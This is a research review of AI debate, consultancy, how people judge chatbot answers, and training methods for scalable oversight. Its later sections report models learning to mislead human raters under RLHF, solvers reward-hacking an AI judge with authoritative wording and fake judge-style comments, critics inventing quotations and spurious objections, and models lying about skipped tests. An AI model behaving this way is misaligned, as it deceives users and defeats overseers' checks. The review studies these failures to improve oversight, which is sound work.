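In a debate, the other copy also argues against the first answer when that answer is right. If the chatbot had first said "ask first", the other copy would have argued that a few normal doses taken with food are fine. She therefore can't judge the answer by whether there is an objection to it. She has to decide which case is better, and she may be no more able to do that than to answer the original question.

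Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and a person decides whether to believe it. They normally assign the answer at random, so the consultant is right half the time. This is a fair test of whether arguments alone lead people to the truth, which matters for models whose honesty is in doubt. But it is also a weak baseline, because people who always defer to the consultant are right only 50% of the time, and nobody would choose to use a chatbot that picked its answer at random.

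In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, as a chatbot normally does and as GPT-4 did in the freelancers' experiment. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, give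 88% as the highest score of Khan's human judges.

Much of that success probably came from debaters being able to quote the hidden text, which gave the judge evidence as well as arguments. Quotations were also the only aid that clearly helped Jain's fact-checkers, for whom a short written debate made no difference.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak AI judges on many kinds of task. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. They also tested models that chose which side to argue. Adding an opponent helped the judge when the model had chosen the wrong side and hurt when it had chosen the right one, with no consistent gain overall.

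### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate would still work on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Mainstream views weren't enough to judge every claim correctly. For example, someone who believes in masks could still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

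GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite scientific sources. The judges could ask questions over three rounds. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Much of debate's advantage came from talking fewer people out of right answers. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, than after consultancy, with a score of 0.335 (lower is better).

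The paper's main results don't include how often GPT-4o was right when asked directly, so they can't show whether the judges did better than they would have by accepting its answers. But the consultancy results can be used to estimate how accurate the model would have to be to match the judges by answering alone. People ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

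Suppose those two rates stayed the same for a consultant that argued for its own answers and was right 80% of the time. People who listened to it would be right about 75% of the time, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. If they accepted everything it argued for, they would be right 80% of the time. If the consultant were right 60% of the time, people who listened to it would be right about 65% of the time, and debate would be the best of the three. Listening to the consultant and always accepting its answer would each match debate if the consultant were right close to 70% of the time. The rates might change, though, because people who learned that a consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, including when it was wrong.

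### Debates about little-known science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know only vaguely, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each item had a true statement and a false one. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable.

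The researchers first asked people a broader question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, dropping some responses at random when necessary. Each person then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as both debater and consultant. The study used judgments from 507 people.

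| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of three people who read the same debate (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

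In the debate group, 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. After consultancy, 16 switched to it and 18 switched away. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the starting score was unusually low. Guessing between two options would give 50% on average, and the final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than that. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

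Two further groups make the effect more convincing. They also read a debate on their question, then discussed it with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, though neither change was significant on its own. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%. This is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here than the headline figure, and with so many people, 59% is clearly above chance. The discussions after the debate added almost nothing to accuracy.

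The people in each voting group never met; the researchers grouped them afterwards, in threes, from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups (62.5%), which is about what the earlier formula gives for three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 47 groups, a difference too small to show that weighting helps.

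People's confidence gave some indication of whether their individual judgments were right. After reading a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the groups the researchers analysed. By the measure used for the voting tests, right answers were about 1.9 times as likely as wrong ones to come with high confidence, which is similar to the best of the agreement signals.

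Asking a model for the answer and believing it would have worked far better than any of this. Carro and colleagues didn't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 was right on its own, but they put the same choices to five other commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Without a debate, those models were right about 84% to 93% of the time, which beats even the weighted vote by about 20 points. Judges in a debate don't see this knowledge, because the format presents both sides as equally likely to be right.

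These AI models were also the "weaker" judges in the paper's title, and debate helped them much less than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The commercial models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate had little to add and could persuade them to abandon a right answer.

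The researchers wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. A more basic limit of nearly all these experiments is that the researchers knew the right answer in advance and made sure one side defended it. If the woman with the sore knee asked whether to take ibuprofen for three days or five, two models could debate the point at length without either arguing that she should call her pharmacist first.

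## How ordinary users respond to confidence, contradictions and self-review

Most chatbot users just want an answer, unlike judges in a debate experiment, who know their job is to judge. How much these users check depends on what in the reply catches their attention.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. People submitted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then had everyone try the same questions again with suggested follow-ups, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same final answer in 44 of the 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

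### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a made-up AI system whose text mostly came from ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this or whether their own answers were right. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

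| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Quotations without a verdict had helped Jain's fact-checkers in a similar way. But someone who accepted everything Theta said would have been right half the time, and no version of the reply made people much more accurate than that.

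Sources might have helped more if people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

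Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The reply about Brazil said "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. A reader can catch the mistake about Brazil without knowing anything about South America, by noticing that 213 is just under half of 430.

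With only three such explanations, the result could reflect those particular questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an August 2025 follow-up with 604 people that addressed this by adding contradictions to right and wrong answers equally. Agreement fell from 85% to 62%, and to 57% among people who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines.

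A contradiction therefore makes people more careful, but it helps them only if wrong answers contain contradictions more often than right ones. That was true of Kim's replies, since none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction.

Looking for contradictions doesn't help when the problem is something the reply leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about a moral situation, shown as a picture with text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the planted contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common type of error in reasoning that models produced without any tampering. The draft reply about ibuprofen has this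 type of error because it never mentions lithium.

The researchers also varied the tone. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%. The phrases barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

Readers can miss even a plain conflict between reasoning and conclusion. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 AI responses, each 42 to 150 words long, to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the responses, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning before it intact. They estimated that participants judged these seven correctly 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. The differences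 between lengths may come from the questions, since each length had only two or three wrong responses, but the choice of questions is less likely to explain why scores were low at every length.

### Several answers at once, and doubt put into words

A chatbot could show users two or three of a model's attempts, including any conflicts between them, instead of only the answer that won a vote. *One vs. Many* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that people thought an AI was less capable when its outputs were inconsistent, but understood the material better. The improvement in understanding was clearest when they read two passages.

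People don't always take disagreement as a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), showing several responses at once had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system. Some users compared the responses to see whether they agreed. Others took the differences as a sign of broad knowledge, which is reasonable for career advice but dangerous if the question is whether to take a medicine and the answers are "yes, with food" and "ask first".

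A chatbot's replies can also express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments that highlighted doubtful passages or added hedging phrases, and they report that some kinds of uncertainty information helped and others didn't. In one of those experiments, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and other co-authors had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. People agreed with the tool less and got more questions right when its replies expressed doubt in the first person.

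Numerical confidence scores may help less. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with an AI's reliability but didn't improve their decisions. If an AI gives ten answers at 70% confidence, a person with no knowledge of the subject still can't tell which ones are wrong. Outside an experiment, though, a doubtful tone could prompt the woman with the sore knee to call a pharmacist.

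### Visible thinking and admitted mistakes

There seems to be no good experiment on the simplest form of displayed self-review. Such an experiment would add "I have double-checked this" to some right answers and some wrong ones, then measure whether people's trust rose more than their accuracy. Several studies come close to testing parts of this.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested displays of "thinking" in a chatbot that gave advice about habits and difficult feelings. For some people, a short statement appeared for five seconds before each reply. One version stressed emotional support, and another stressed expertise, for example by mentioning "evidence-based strategies". Although the researchers used the same instructions to produce the advice in every group, people described the chatbot with the expertise statements as trustworthy and competent, and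 the one that showed no thinking as making little effort. The statements didn't report any checking, and the advice had no right answer, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

Admitting a mistake can also improve how people rate a chatbot. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups, and rated its expertise higher by a similar margin. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check its own statements "makes him appear more honest".

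Drew made the same mistake in every group, so the extra trust didn't reflect a better record. That trust might be justified if chatbots that correct themselves are more reliable in general, but the study couldn't test this because the researchers scripted both the mistake and the correction. The study also had no group in which Drew "corrected" a true statement, as real models fairly often do when they revise their answers.

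It may also matter whether a chatbot admits a mistake before or after the user complains. Drew brought up its mistake unprompted. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed everyday users, one of whom found it "a bit suspicious" when a chatbot apologised after a complaint and went along with the user without proper reasoning. That suspicion is reasonable, because some models abandon many right answers when challenged.

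Palod and colleagues ran the closest test of whether visible reasoning helps people judge an answer. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly, and most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answers.

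| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. This result is more favorable to reasoning traces than their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which fits that conclusion better. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

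None of the displays made acceptance a strong sign that an answer was right. Accepted answers were right 53% of the time when people saw only the answer, 58% with the full reasoning and 59% with both arguments. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, so the 59% figure doesn't show what would happen if the answering model criticised its own answer.

A model's reflection within its reasoning can be hard to use, even for people who try. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports interviews in which several readers found long reasoning traces repetitive and couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model had started correcting itself. *ReTrace* (2025) tested three ways of displaying these traces. Some participants became more doubtful after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly, while most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood how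 the model had reached it. The questions were so easy that people judged about nine in ten answers correctly with any display, so the study doesn't show which reaction served them better.

### What people prefer to read

The format people like best may not be the one that helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people, including a bare answer, a simple chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and the winning answer of a vote with its agreement score. People preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in simpler chains of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms about sound reasoning, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check.

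Helpfulness ratings were similarly misleading in Palod's study. People called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the model's actual reasoning 56.5%. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Reasoning that makes no sense to readers may help them avoid wrong answers more than reasoning that reads well, at least when half the answers are wrong.

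Public voting sites ask people to choose between two replies on a much larger scale. In 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, estimated how much style affected the votes. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed places in the ranking once the team adjusted for it. The votes still reflect quality, but less so when the voter can't judge the content.

The same problem arises with medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people doctors' answers to health questions and an AI's answers, some of which physicians had marked as inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart, and rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

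### Using a chatbot for a real decision

In all these experiments, people received a finished reply. In ordinary use, people also decide what to tell the chatbot and what to take from the conversation, and they can make mistakes at either step. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested the whole process in a randomised trial, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

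When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Some left important details out of their messages, and others missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

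These models are old now, but a better model would not by itself remove either problem. Self-critique could help with the first if it led the model to ask the user a question. If the woman with the sore knee never mentions that she takes lithium, checking the answer "yes, with food" against her message alone will not reveal anything wrong with it.

A user might check the answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people explained how they had decided whether to check a chatbot's replies. 33 said they always did, 115 said it depended, and 51 didn't mention checking at all. Many went by whether an answer sounded wrong, which does little to catch wrong answers that sound right. When a web search disagreed with the chatbot, some people preferred the search results.

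*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), which followed 22 people through 88 search sessions, found almost no correlation (0.03) between using at least one checking tactic and getting the answer right. People may check more when a question is hard, which would hide some of the benefit. The most common tactic, relying on a source they already trusted, was also a weak one.

The users surveyed in *Verification Without Distrust* most often said sources would make them confident enough to skip double-checking. Few of Kim's participants opened a link, so sources might reassure many people who never read them.

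The problem is harder with software, because someone who can't read code can see whether an app works but not whether it is secure. There seems to be no good trial of such people relying on an AI's review of its own code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues studied people who could program, and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

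Asking the model to keep improving the code may make the code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) put 400 code samples through repeated rounds of AI "improvement" and found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. No users took part, and newer models may do better. But a person who judged each round by trying out the app would have seen no sign of these vulnerabilities.

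### Learning from experience

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot by using it. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much this record affected them.

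When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive in that condition. The researchers had chosen two-option questions that people tend to get wrong, with an average score of 47%, so false answers may have seemed unusually plausible. On easier questions, people would presumably notice a bad record sooner.

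Chatbot users rarely find out later what the right answer was. If the woman takes the ibuprofen and feels fine for two days, she may conclude that the advice was good, although lithium can build up without her noticing at first.

Some AI users also misjudge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants got 13 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT probably did help. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

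The participants thought that ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.7. They estimated their own score at close to that, which suggests that they were partly grading the tool. People who knew more about the technology were more confident and less accurate in judging themselves. However, the study had no group without AI, and people often overrate themselves anyway. These participants guessed that they would have scored 11.6 on their own, about two more than the earlier sample scored.

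The overestimate doesn't appear in every setting. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people estimated their scores on a six-question test at the end of a learning task, and on average they guessed too low. Those who used an ordinary AI assistant were out by 0.5 points and those who worked without AI by 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On a measure of this tendency where 0.5 is chance, the group with the assistant scored 0.70 and the group without it 0.75.

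## Training experiments: whether critiques stay honest when models are rewarded for them

The experiments so far used a model's answers and critiques as they were. But developers also train models on people's reactions, which makes the kinds of responses people approve of more common. If those people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training could make wrong answers, and the critiques that defend them, more convincing.

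### Approval from people who can't check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the model's outputs.

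In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from a reward model based on votes at Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. In the programming task, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

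New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Computer science and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were right.

| Task and source of the reward | People's judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
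|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After models were trained with the first kind of reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

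Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it contradicted itself less often, and its invented evidence was more believable. Contradictions were one of the few warnings that Kim's chatbot users could act on without knowing the subject. Incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

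Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later re-examined Wen's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received no passage, so they could score arguments only on how they sounded. Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't had the whole text either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, and that Wen's paper never mentioned the restriction.

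They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, where a model's reward rises while its real performance falls. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions, so the human results are still valid measurements of those models.

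The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the model and its raters the text they need. But it also makes the study more relevant to the situation of the woman with the sore knee, who, like a reward model without the passage, can judge a reply about ibuprofen only by how it reads. In the corrected run, giving the right answer was a good way to earn the reward, and the model learned to give it.

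### Training for answers that are easier to check

Developers could instead reward a model for writing answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Each round of their method starts by training a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then train a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In both, it gets the most reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but they must be right in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier's training includes the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round should stop working in the next.

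To see whether this also helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first tested a model trained only to get the right answer. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

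With the helpful prover, people's judgments became faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended about as accurate as they had been for the original model. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Over the same rounds, contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although the researchers warn that this test had design flaws. Both provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training makes it better at both explaining clearly and hiding errors. A user benefits only if the model stays in its helpful role.

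Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then learns to rewrite its solution in a form a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver answered 57.0% of a set of school maths problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model they trained to do both jobs got 22.3%.

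Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, so the reader still has to find the mistake. Both methods need an answer key during training, and none of these studies tested whether the clearer style carries over to subjects that don't have one.

### An opposing critic as a source of rewards

When there is no answer key, developers can have another model judge each answer and use its verdict as the reward. The judge may be weaker than the model in training, for example if it is from the previous generation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares three ways of helping such a judge label answers as right or wrong.

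In the simplest setup, the judge saw only the problem and the answer. In open consultancy, the judge also read the answering model's defence of its answer. In debate, a critic read the answer, decided whether to agree with it, and argued its view alongside the answering model. The critic was the same model in a separate role, so this was close to self-critique. Unlike the debaters in most of the experiments with human judges, the critic didn't have to attack an answer it considered right.

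The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. They scored the judge's labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Answering model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
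|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong answers matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to give more like it.

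Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairs that gained and the two that didn't. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was with the answer alone, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the two sides had said instead of working through the problem. Because there were only five pairs, and both conditions were present or absent together, the study can't show which matters more.

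Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, and on the programming problems a second independent consultant didn't close the gap. One independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers, but the critic in this study had never been rewarded for winning.

### What happens to a critic that earns rewards for winning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the answer key only for measurement.

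In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of yes votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. If six of the eight votes were yes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, these fake comments appeared about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

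With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful than the higher peak because the researchers needed the answer key to find the peak, and developers without one wouldn't know when to stop training. The runs with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without it and spent half of each batch training the critic. Slower learning might explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though probably not the higher peak.

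The critic did not stay honest. Its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections concerned steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

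With an even weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and was limited to replies under 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold or capitals. Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the judge's weakness. Such rebuttals had added almost nothing in Elasky's test, so they may matter more once critics have learned to mislead the judge.

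Even with the stronger judge, the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured them. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, but they note that a low word limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

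Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues summarise. Debate training made the solver more accurate at maths, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The set-ups also differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could solve most of its easier problem set before training, and they think this led Wells's team to limit the model's reasoning artificially.

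In both experiments, debate training improved the solver's answers even though the critic learned to make misleading objections. A user could benefit from the better answers without reading the critiques. If she did read them, she would find an objection to almost every answer, whether or not it was right.

### Rewarding an honest report

A critic rewarded for objecting has little incentive to admit that an answer is right. Developers could instead reward it for accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tried two such rewards, both using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Convincing a weaker judge that a solution is wrong is a separate skill from recognizing that it is wrong, and seems harder to train.

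*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reconsider their own answers to science questions. It rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer and for keeping a right one, and penalises it for abandoning a right one under pressure. This made two small models (4 and 9 billion parameters) more accurate after criticism. The method directly targets the repair and spoiling rates from the earlier calculations, but it needs marked answers.

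OpenAI's work on "confessions" deals with faults that a model can recognize but may not report. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues have a model answer, then write a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer.

To see why the separation matters, suppose a model skips a test it was told to run, claims to have run it, and earns one point because the grader doesn't notice. Training will favour silence if the model would lose the point by admitting this. If it keeps the point either way and earns a further reward for an honest report, it has nothing to gain from silence. This still depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the second reward, because a grader that can't tell a true report from a false one could reward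 a false but plausible report.

Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations unlike those in its training. When the model lied or hid shortcomings in its answers, it often admitted this in its reports, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

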